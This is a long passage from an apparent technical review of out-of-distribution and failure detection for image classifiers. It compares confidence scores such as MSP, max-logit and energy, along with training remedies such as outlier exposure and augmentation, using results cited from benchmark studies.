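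Researchers could test whether ink removes the evidence for a diagnosis by showing dermatologists the same lesions with and without ink and comparing their answers. If it does, their accuracy should fall towards chance when the ink is present. Using the same lesions would also separate the effect of the ink from the difficulty of the lesions that doctors choose to mark.

Experiments of this kind can't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. An app that sorts holiday photos and a car that has to brake for pedestrians could have the same error rate at dusk and still need opposite policies. People also have to choose what a label covers, as with the cat at the gate, and how to treat lucky guesses. Data can show that a group of answers is no better than guessing, but a hospital has to decide whether it wants to see them anyway.

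Even a perfectly accurate model should sometimes flag a shifted input instead of classifying it. For example, if patients consented to the use of a diagnostic model at only one hospital, the model should flag X-rays from other hospitals.

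## Should the standard be whether the model's answer is right?

A dimmed photograph of a dog does no harm if the classifier still answers "dog", and even a sharp one can do harm if it answers "cat". Several research groups have therefore concluded that a detector should flag an input exactly when the classifier gets it wrong, whatever the cause. In the example of the 1,100 dimmed photos, this is the policy that flags both new classes and errors. Researchers call the corresponding test failure detection.

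### The scope of a model

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. A perfect monitor accepts everything in $D_f$ and flags everything else, which they call "out of model scope". New classes always fall outside the scope, while an image from a known class can fall on either side, however it looks.

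They illustrate the idea by brightening CIFAR-10 test images in steps. A ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of the increasingly bright versions. The first step lowers accuracy by about 13 points but leaves most answers right, so it is unclear whether those images should count as out-of-distribution. Any cut-off on brightness would be arbitrary, but anyone with the labels can check which answers are wrong.

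If the standard is whether the classifier's answer is right, an OOD detector can fail even if it never confuses ID and OOD inputs. It makes the system less available when it rejects shifted images that the classifier gets right, and less safe when it accepts ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed more errors when the OOD inputs were altered images of known classes.

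The share of errors that a new-class detector misses depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the classifier gets all of these wrong, along with 20% of the other 9,900. It makes 2,080 errors. A perfect detector of new classes catches 100 of them and misses the other 1,980, or 95%.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give each input $x$ with true class $y$ a label that depends on the deployed model:

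$$z(x) = \begin{cases} +1 \;(\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y, \\ -1 \;(\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y. \end{cases}$$

If the standard is whether the model's answer is right, both sides of the dispute over shifted images are special cases. Accepting every shifted image of a known class would be correct for a classifier that never made mistakes on known classes, and rejecting them all would be correct for one that got every ordinary image right and every shifted one wrong. Real classifiers fall in between. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP was right 60.6% of the time.

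### Answering only when confident enough

Selective classification has the same goal: a model answers only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Researchers have mostly studied selective classification on inputs from the training distribution. Model-specific detection extends it to shifted images and new classes.

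A common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all thresholds. Suppose a model ranks four answers by confidence and only the third is wrong. If it gives only the top answer, then the top two, the top three and all four, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong answer were ranked last, the average would be 0.063.

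*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) recommends AURC because it reflects both how many errors a classifier makes and how well the score ranks them. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a method can improve its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to spot. One of the paper's examples is ConfidNet, an added network that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than an MSP computed from 50 passes with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets.

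Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recount that Traub and colleagues proposed a replacement for AURC in 2024 that measures the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. In the four-answer example, the new measure divides the number of accepted errors by four at every threshold. Moving the error from third place to first doubles this score, from 0.125 to 0.25. AURC more than triples, from 0.146 to 0.521, because it gives a few very confident errors much more weight.

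### MSP takes the lead

Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with newer scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. MSP or its dropout version was best or close to best on ordinary test images and under every kind of shift except new classes. The table gives AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, max-logit | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, max-logit |
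|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 238 | 226 |
| House numbers | 533 | 544 | 456 | 452 |

Rounding has sometimes put MSP at a disadvantage in other comparisons. A computer stores a probability very close to 1 as exactly 1, which erases the ranking among the most confident answers. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 94.9% in 64-bit precision but only 85.9% in the usual 32-bit precision. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit precision throughout.

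Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran their ImageNet-OOD tests as failure detection, where the detector should accept correctly classified images of known classes and flag both misclassified ones and all images of new classes. The table gives AUROCs for six of their nine scores. The new classes come from ImageNet-OOD in every column except the last.

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K, with OpenImage-O |
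|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| Max-logit | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 89.2 |
| Energy | 75.5 | 66.4 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| Max-Cosine | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 82.5 | 88.7 |
| ASH-B | 67.7 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 81.0 | 88.3 |

MSP does best in every column, and the three scores left out (Mahalanobis, KNN and ReAct) do worse than these six on all five tests. On renditions and sketches, MSP was slightly worse than chance at telling known classes from new ones. It reaches 76% or more here because the classifier gets many of the low-scoring shifted images wrong, and flagging them now counts as a success.

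Later work mostly supports this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found in 2026 that scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassified images of known classes, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Under stronger shifts, other scores did best, and which ones depended on the network. They also cite a 2023 study by Bungert and colleagues on four biomedical image collections, in which no advanced method consistently beat MSP. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns models that combine several kinds of input, cites evidence that methods tuned for OOD detection tend to do worse at finding failures.

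There are exceptions. Guérin and colleagues found the benefits of ReAct easier to see on small images when they judged it by the classifier's errors, but in the ImageNet-OOD tests ReAct trailed MSP by 10 to 28 points.

MSP can also outperform other detectors and still perform poorly. Averly and Chao tested it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier had confidently misclassified. The standard ResNet-50 got none of them right. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, MSP accepted 81.5% of these wrong answers.

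### Why max-logit wins one test and loses the other

Max-logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes (80.5% against 79.8%) but clearly worse at finding failures (84.1% against 86.9%) when the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs and the new classes come from ImageNet-OOD. This looks odd, because a detector should flag the new-class images in both tests.

The difference comes from the images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong, which a detector should accept in the first test and flag in the second. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that MSP and max-logit ranked the new-class images almost identically. MSP ranked the correctly classified images slightly higher, but max-logit ranked more of the misclassified images high.

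An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images of known classes right and 20 wrong, and is also given 80 images of new classes. The first three rows give the percentage of pairs in which the first image scores higher than the second.

| Comparison | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| Known and right, against new | 85 | 85 |
| Known and wrong, against new | 55 | 62 |
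| Known and right, against known and wrong | 86 | 80 |
| AUROC for finding new classes | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| AUROC for finding failures | 85.2 | 84.0 |

The new-class AUROC for MSP is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 55 = 79.0$, and its failure AUROC is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 86 = 85.2$. MSP and max-logit separate right answers from new classes equally well. Max-logit has a higher new-class AUROC and a lower failure AUROC than MSP only because it gives higher scores to the classifier's mistakes.

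The ambiguous husky suggests why this happens. Its logits of 6 for husky and 5.9 for malamute give it a high max-logit score but an MSP of only 0.523. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets nearly half of such pictures wrong. A detector of new classes should accept them all, since they show known breeds, but a detector of failures could reasonably reject them.

The energy score shows the same pattern. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes. MSP separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 82.1% for energy. With wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as OOD data, energy was better than MSP at separating these photographs from all known images. But it was no better at separating them from the known images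 the model classified correctly (94.1% against 94.2%), so energy's advantage came from the images the model got wrong.

This does not explain every gain. When Jaeger and colleagues tested new classes, they removed the known images that the model had misclassified. On CIFAR-10, max-logit still had a slightly lower AURC than MSP for all three sets of new classes, so some of its advantage on small images seems to be real.

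### Adding a second signal to softmax

Xia and Bouganis looked for a score that keeps MSP's ability to find errors and also catches more OOD inputs. Their method, SIRC, starts from a softmax score and multiplies the remaining doubt by a factor that grows when the features look unusual. With MSP, it is

$$C(x) = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right),$$

where a higher $C$ means a more trustworthy answer. The second signal, $S_2$, is either the size of the feature vector or the negative of its residual, the part that lies outside the main directions of the training features. By default, $a$ is three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of known images, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation.

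For an input with an average $S_2$, the second bracket is 1.05, so the ranking follows MSP. If $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4, and an answer with an MSP of 0.97 ranks level with one that has an average $S_2$ and an MSP of 0.76. The second signal has no effect when the MSP is exactly 1, because the first bracket is then zero, so rounding could remove its effect for very confident answers.

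In the same ResNet-50, SIRC with the residual separated right answers from wrong ones as well as MSP did. Its average AUROC for separating correctly answered inputs from those in nine OOD datasets was 92.6%, against 91.0% for MSP. The gain was largest on random noise, where the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On unseen ImageNet classes similar to the known ones, the AUROC stayed at about 85.5%, so SIRC did not help with near-OOD inputs.

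Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested SIRC on known and OOD images together, with mixed results. On CIFAR-100, the version using MSP and feature size lowered AURC slightly, from 202.6 to 199.2 with near-OOD images and from 368.1 to 355.0 with far-OOD images (again multiplied by 1,000). With a transformer trained on ImageNet, that version did slightly worse than plain MSP on both groups.

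### One score or two?

The best score also depends on which errors are common. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes every kind of shift with two distributions, $p_c$ for inputs the model gets right and $p_w$ for inputs it gets wrong, and builds its scores on the ratio

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

This standard removes the need to decide whether an input is semantically or covariate shifted. But $p_w$ is a mixture of misclassified images of known classes and images of new classes. If a wildlife camera moves to a forest with more unknown species, $p_w$ changes, and the best ranking can change too.

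Xia and Bouganis observed this when they varied the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalty for accepting them. MSP was best when misclassified known images made up most of the risk. As OOD inputs became more common or were penalized more heavily, other scores caught up, particularly on data very different from the training images.

Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that a single score is too restrictive. They accept an answer only if it passes two thresholds:

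$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{ID}}.$$

The first score measures how familiar the input looks, and the second, usually MSP, measures how likely the answer is to be right. With the best possible thresholds, using both scores never does worse than using either alone, because setting one threshold low enough makes that score irrelevant.

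On the ImageNet transformer, adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP reduced AURC by 21% with far-OOD images but only 6% with near-OOD ones. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, chosen with the test labels. In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested them on handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of known images that the system answers correctly. Using MSP and ReAct together kept a small advantage, with an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for ReAct alone and 24.4 for MSP alone.

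### A label that changes with the model

Under the correctness standard, a detector should accept an image for one classifier and flag it for another if only the first classifies it correctly. On ImageNet-R, the accuracies of Averly and Chao's two ResNet-50s differ by 24.4 points, so at least 24.4% of the images should be accepted for one network and flagged for the other. The standard network was less accurate on ImageNet-R but more accurate on ImageNet-V2 (72.4% against 59.5%).

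This dependence is useful to someone running a single system, because a more robust classifier should interrupt its users less often. It makes research harder, though, because two classifiers no longer share a test set, and a detector that changes the classifier's answers also changes its own test labels. Averly and Chao left ReAct out of their comparison for this reason. An operator who updates the model needs to recheck the detector, since some inputs that used to need a flag no longer do.

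The standard that Guérin and colleagues call unambiguous avoids having to decide where a distribution ends, but it assumes that someone can decide the correct answer for every input. They ask whether one of their brightest images, of a dog almost lost in white, should still count as a dog. If people can't agree, there is no $\Omega(x)$ to compare the prediction with. A similar problem affects ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes. If the dataset records only one of them, a classifier that correctly names another fails by this standard.

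### Finding new classes

A biologist looking for undescribed species needs more than a list of the classifier's errors. In the earlier example, a perfect failure detector flags all 2,080 misclassified photographs, but only 100 of those photographs show new classes. The biologist would have to sort through 1,980 misidentified photographs of known species to find them.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky accept that new-class detection remains useful for systems that collect data and keep learning. Li, Lu and colleagues, who criticised confidence-based detectors for answering the wrong question, want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate would suit the biologist, though it would not show which known species the classifier confuses.

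Two separate scores could serve both purposes. Photographs with a low familiarity score could go to the biologist, and those where only the MSP is low could go to someone who checks identifications. However, the results on near-OOD images suggest that the familiarity score would often miss species similar to the known ones.

### Lucky answers

A classifier can also be right by chance. At the highest brightness in Guérin and colleagues' example, it got 37.9% of the images right. Suppose it recognised some of them and guessed evenly among the ten classes for the rest. It would have recognised 31% and guessed another 7% correctly, so nearly one in five of its right answers would be luck. Under the definition of model scope, the images it guessed correctly are still safe to accept.

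A classifier can also be right by luck when ink hides the edge of a skin lesion. If it guesses between malignant and benign, and both are equally common, half its guesses will be right on average. A perfect monitor would have to accept those and flag the rest, although nothing in the photographs distinguishes them.

Selective classification largely avoids this problem if the score is an accurate probability that the answer is right, because a threshold of 0.95 would then flag every unreadable photograph. In a test, the unreadable photographs that the model guessed correctly would count as false alarms, but no detector could accept those without also accepting the ones it guessed wrong.

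The problem is harder to avoid when one class is much more common. Suppose 90% of lesions are benign, and the classifier answers "benign" whenever ink hides the lesion. It would be right 90% of the time, so a system that allows a 10% error rate would accept all of these answers, including the wrong answer for every patient whose hidden lesion is malignant.

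## Do larger models or different training close the gap?

A detector can catch more wolves if the network learns features that distinguish them from huskies, or if the score makes better use of the features the network already has. Most remedies change the training, and a few only add to the score. Any of them can also change how a blurred husky scores, so a detector that catches more new classes may also flag more images of known ones.

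### Pre-training and scale

Training a network on three breeds of dog does little to teach it what distinguishes a wolf. Pre-training makes it more likely to learn such features, because the network learns from a large and varied collection before developers adapt it to their own classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) studies this approach. Li and colleagues cite it among the evidence that larger networks and more pre-training data reliably improve benchmark results, because the networks learn more varied and better features.

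Li and colleagues tested networks of very different sizes on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of new-class images that the detector accepts.

| Network | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained with CLIP | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

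Larger networks do better, but MSP on the largest one still accepts more than half of the new-class images. Even a linear probe trained on that network's features, with labelled examples of both known and new classes, had an AUROC below 95%. Li and colleagues attribute the probe's remaining error to indistinguishable features, although a curved boundary might remove some of it. The best of six standard scores did worse than the probe at every network size. Much of that difference disappeared when they used OOD examples to pick the feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance, so a detector on a larger network still needs a way to find the useful directions.

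The data used to pre-train a network can matter more than the network's size. Li and colleagues plotted MSP's AUROC against classification accuracy for 54 networks. The two rose together up to an accuracy of about 75%, and above that the AUROC varied much more. The best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, and their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so these networks had already trained on the classes that were supposed to be new to them.

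Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who wants a dog classifier to reject wolves benefits from a network that has already learned about wolves. But the result provides little evidence about things that no training collection contains, such as an undescribed species, which is why Lang trained the bird and insect networks from scratch. The same doubt applies to DINOv2 and CLIP, because their internet-scale training collections very probably include pictures of the tools, furniture and clothing in ImageNet-OOD.

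Two comparisons of DINOv2 with a transformer trained on labels gave conflicting results on near inputs. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear final layer to DINOv2's features and found that it beat the supervised network on near and far inputs, in both standard and full-spectrum tests. Dai and colleagues found that max-logit had a near AUROC of 73.9% on the supervised network and 70.8% on DINOv2, and that energy also did worse on DINOv2.

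The choice of supervised network may explain the conflict. Shin and Kim report a near AUROC of 68.3% for max-logit on a public ViT of the same size. Dai and colleagues trained a new final layer on their network for 20 epochs, and it scored over five points higher. DINOv2's 70.8% falls between the two scores.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, pre-training without labels did not make max-logit more tolerant of changes in image appearance. When they counted shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, AUROC on near-distribution inputs fell by between 15 and 16 points on both networks, to 58.4% on the supervised one and 55.1% on DINOv2.

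### Adding the names of likely intruders

CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class. A user of a CLIP-based dog classifier can therefore add "wolf" and "coyote" without collecting pictures of either.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use a multimodal language model to suggest such names. For near inputs, their method works as follows:

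1. Average the CLIP features of each known class's images, and pick the image closest to the average as the representative of that class.
2. Give this image and the class name to the language model, and have it list a fixed number of classes that look similar.
3. Compare each new picture with the names of all $K$ known classes and all $L$ suggested ones, and apply softmax to the similarities.
4. Subtract a quarter of the highest probability among the suggested names from the highest probability among the known ones:

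$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i(x) - 0.25 \max_{K < j \le K+L} p_j(x).$$

Suppose a picture of a husky gets a probability of 0.80 for "husky" and 0.12 for "wolf", and a picture of a wolf gets 0.30 and 0.60. Their scores are 0.77 and 0.15. If the list had only the three breeds, the same similarities would give MSPs of 0.91 and 0.75, which are much closer together.

The method can only use outliers that the language model suggests, and the suggestions depend on the prompt. When Xu and colleagues showed the model pictures of the known classes, it suggested outliers similar to those pictures, which suits near inputs but worked poorly on far ones. For far inputs, they instead showed it a generated picture of an unrelated object. A user who does not know which kind of input to expect would need both lists of outliers.

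CLIP's effect on shifted images is only partly known. Zhang and colleagues found CLIP clearly better than a supervised network at detecting far inputs, including when blurred and redrawn images of known classes counted as familiar. Their comparison on near inputs was inconclusive. They tested only MSP and max-logit, so the results do not cover scores that use added names.

### Training for low confidence on outliers

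Outlier exposure changes the training of an ordinary classifier. Developers collect images of other things and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. With $K$ classes and a weight $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the usual one, and the second is lowest when every $p_k(x')$ equals $1/K$.

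This addresses Li and colleagues' complaint that softmax expresses only which known label applies. Let $q$ be the probability that a given image comes from the known classes, in an equal mix of training images and outliers. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the network outputs

$$q\,p_k + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

for class $k$. For the earlier husky ($q = 0.99$) and wolf ($q = 0.01$), both with $p_{\text{husky}} = 0.976$ among three breeds, the ideal MSPs are 0.97 and 0.34. Ordinary training would give 0.976 for both. However, $q$ refers to the outliers used in training. If those were all cups and skyscrapers, nothing in the loss would push the wolf's $q$ towards zero.

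Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. The table gives near AUROC, then far AUROC, for a ResNet-18.

| Training data | MSP, ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 |

The outliers for the two CIFAR networks came from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the eight-point gain on near-distribution inputs for CIFAR-100 to the similarity between these outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near collections. Tiny ImageNet could account for the whole gain, since an AUROC of 98.1% on it would produce the reported 88.30% average even if AUROC on the other collection, CIFAR-10, had stayed at the 78.47% reported for ordinary training. The outliers and Tiny ImageNet are both shrunken ImageNet photographs,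 so the network may partly have learned to recognise their source.

On ImageNet-200, near detection improved by only 1.5 points, and far detection got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues did not run the method on ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test classes.

The drawback of outlier exposure is lower accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 classes as outliers, then tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other collections with the same kinds of object, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%. They attribute the drop to the training, which teaches the network to be uncertain over a large range of images.

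The choice of outliers may have contributed to the loss. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, so a network trained to give low confidence on ImageNet-like pictures could also give low confidence on a truck from STL-10. Corrupted CIFAR-10 images don't come from ImageNet, so this would explain only part of the loss.

In Zhang and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, near AUROC rose by 6.8 points while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 points, though Li and colleagues describe the accuracy loss in their own runs as significant. Neither result measures the share of correctly classified shifted images that the detector flags, so a developer who tested only ordinary images and new classes would hardly notice if that share rose. The formula suggests that it would, because a blurred husky that resembles the outliers more than the training photographs has a low $q$ and should therefore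 get a low MSP.

### Outliers made from the network's own features

It is hard to collect pictures of every dog breed that a classifier might meet. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, generate artificial outliers as feature vectors, without any pictures. They start at a class's average feature vector $\mu$ and move along a direction $v$ in which the training features hardly vary:

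$$z = \mu + a\,v.$$

If the step $a$ is too small, the resulting vector looks like any other member of the class, and if it is too large, the outlier is so easy to detect that the network learns nothing from it. Karzanov and Detyniecki set aside some known images and compute the Mahalanobis distance of their features from the class average. They then choose $a$ so that the artificial outlier lies as far out as the most distant 1% to 5% of those images. An extra term in the loss pushes the energy scores of real and artificial features apart.

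With the energy score, this raised the AUROC from 88.35% to 99.55% for unseen dog breeds, and from 69.74% to 79.23% for unseen eye diseases on a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy. In both tests, the unseen classes are close in meaning to the known ones. For example, a Labrador is hard to tell from a golden retriever. But the pictures of other eye diseases come from a separate collection, so differences between cameras may have made them easier to detect.

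The dog result is also hard to compare with results from other detectors. On the same breeds, the paper lists an AUROC of 56.15% for MSP and an area under the precision-recall curve of 14%, against 98% for energy on the network without artificial outliers. The gap suggests that the MSP and energy rows come from different test set-ups. The FPR95 figures for energy-based detection on dogs, with or without artificial outliers, are 80%, 5% and 0%, which would fit a test with as few as twenty in-distribution or twenty out-of-distribution pictures.

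One of their tests covers covariate shift. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training, then swapped the colours and treated the recoloured digits as OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary digits, the network trained without outliers accepted 32.5% of the recoloured ones, and the network trained with artificial outliers accepted 1%. By the standard of full-spectrum detection, training with outliers made the detector much worse, because it flagged nearly every known digit that had a new colour. It is less clear that this is worse if the classifier's answer matters, since a network that had learned to identify digits by colour would give the wrong digit.

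### An extra class for everything else

Outlier exposure leaves the list of classes unchanged. A more direct option is to add a class, "other", and train the classifier to assign outliers to it. The classifier can then express $1 - q$, the probability that no known label applies, as the probability of "other".

Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18, using keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100 as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "other". When they showed the network the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, it correctly placed bottles and cans in "other" but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

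The failure follows from the training, because fur or a rounded body is enough to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, and a hamster has both. Like any class, an "other" class covers what resembles its examples, but things that are neither cats nor dogs, for instance, have nothing else in common. The test was extreme, with only two known classes and two kinds of outlier, and a wider choice of examples would presumably cover more. Li and colleagues consider the approach realistic only when the examples represent the inputs the system will receive, which is unlikely for something like an autonomous car.

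They did not test the extra class on shifted images, where its training examples could cause errors. If every "other" picture in a dog classifier's training set came from a cheap camera, the network could learn the camera's blur as a sign of "other" and classify blurred huskies as "other" too.

### Disagreement between networks

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because training did not determine the answer. Researchers call the second kind epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods estimate it using many sets of weights that fit the training data, and an ensemble approximates this with several separately trained networks.

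If $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions $p^{(m)}$ of $M$ networks, and $H$ is the entropy, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \text{disagreement}.$$

The table shows an invented case with two networks and the classes husky, malamute and beagle.

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline husky | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0 |
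| Wolf | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Each network alone would rank the wolf as more familiar than the borderline husky. Ranking the images by how much the networks disagree puts them in the right order, so it could remove the errors caused by ambiguous images of known classes. This method cannot help if both networks confidently label the wolf "husky", which is likely when they have learned the same features.

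Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using epistemic uncertainty for detection. With more training data, fewer sets of weights remain plausible, and in the limit only one is left. Epistemic uncertainty then vanishes, even though the model can still receive inputs from classes it was not trained on. They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a Bayesian final layer on top of features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary classifier.

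The demonstration may be too pessimistic about ensembles. With the features fixed, a final layer for three classes has few weights, and enough data can determine them. A whole network has many more weights. Two networks could use different features and still agree on every photograph of a dog, and training on more dog photographs would not force them to agree about wolves. But in Lang's tests on new birds from a known genus, disagreement among five networks did slightly worse than a single network's max-logit score.

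Disagreement between networks does not by itself distinguish a new class from a new appearance of a known class. Two networks that rely on different details of a husky's coat may disagree once blur removes those details, even though the image still shows a husky.

### Altered copies of the training images

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image that keep the original label. AugMix, for example, applies several random changes to an image, blends the results, and trains the network to make similar predictions for the original and the blends. Its designers wanted classifiers that cope better with corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it also helps detect new classes.

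On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised the near-distribution AUROC of MSP from 76.02% to 77.49% and that of ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best near-distribution result in the benchmark. Classification accuracy also rose, from 76.18% to 77.63%. A suggested explanation is that varied training images discourage the network from relying on incidental patterns, which an unfamiliar picture may also contain. If the network has learned to look at the animal, for example, snow in a photograph of a wolf should add less to its confidence.

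The benefit of data augmentation depends on the method and the dataset. On ImageNet-200, AugMix improved the near-OOD AUROC of MSP by only 0.15 points. StyleAugment, which changes textures and colours more drastically, lowered it by over two points and reduced accuracy.

Training methods designed for detection have not carried over to large datasets either. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached a near AUROC of 92.68% on CIFAR-10, 4.7 points above MSP with ordinary training. It led by only half a point on ImageNet-1K and trailed by almost four points on CIFAR-100.

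Augmentation is the only remedy here with direct evidence of improvement on shifted images. In the full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised MSP's near AUROC from 60.79% to 63.14%, and accuracy on the mixed pool of ordinary and shifted images from 54.35% to 57.46%. With the contribution of the ordinary photographs removed, as before, the AUROC for the shifted images rises from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to about 50%, which is chance level.

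SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, gained more from AugMix. Its full-spectrum near AUROC rose from 61.21% to 69.66%. Far detection did not benefit in the same way, as SHE stayed at about 83% and GradNorm lost two points.

### A signal from each class's own directions

The per-class signal that Shin and Kim added to existing detectors belongs to a method called PLUS, which leaves the classifier unchanged. The steps are:

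1. *Rescale.* Divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts.
2. *Build a dictionary.* Train a sparse autoencoder on the features of the training images. It learns 6,144 directions and describes each image with at most 32 of them.
3. *Choose directions for each class.* Average the activation of every direction over the class's training images and keep the 16 highest. Two images of the same class share few active directions, so without a fixed set there would be no common axes along which to compare them.
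4. *Measure the class's normal spread.* Convert the 16 directions into perpendicular axes $Q_c$, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the class's training images along them.
5. *Score a new image.* Take the class $c$ that the classifier predicts and compute

$$z(x) = \big\lVert \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\big(Q_c^{\top}(x - b) - \mu_c\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the rescaled feature vector and $b$ is a constant offset from the autoencoder.

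6. *Combine.* Put $z$ and the existing score on a common scale, using correctly classified images that were not part of the training set. Then add half of $z$ to the existing score, with both oriented so that higher means less familiar.

The covariance gives a small deviation more weight along an axis where huskies vary little. Suppose that huskies vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the first and 0.02 on the second. A wolf that deviates from the mean by 0.06 on both axes scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on the first and $3^2 = 9$ on the second. The total of 9.36 is far above the husky average of 2.

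AUROC on near-distribution inputs rose in all 126 combinations of detector and network. MSP gained 3.3 points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-T, and 4.6 on ViT-B/16. Some of the largest gains were in detectors that had performed very poorly. For example, ASH on Swin-T rose from 46.5% to 70.8%, still well below plain MSP.

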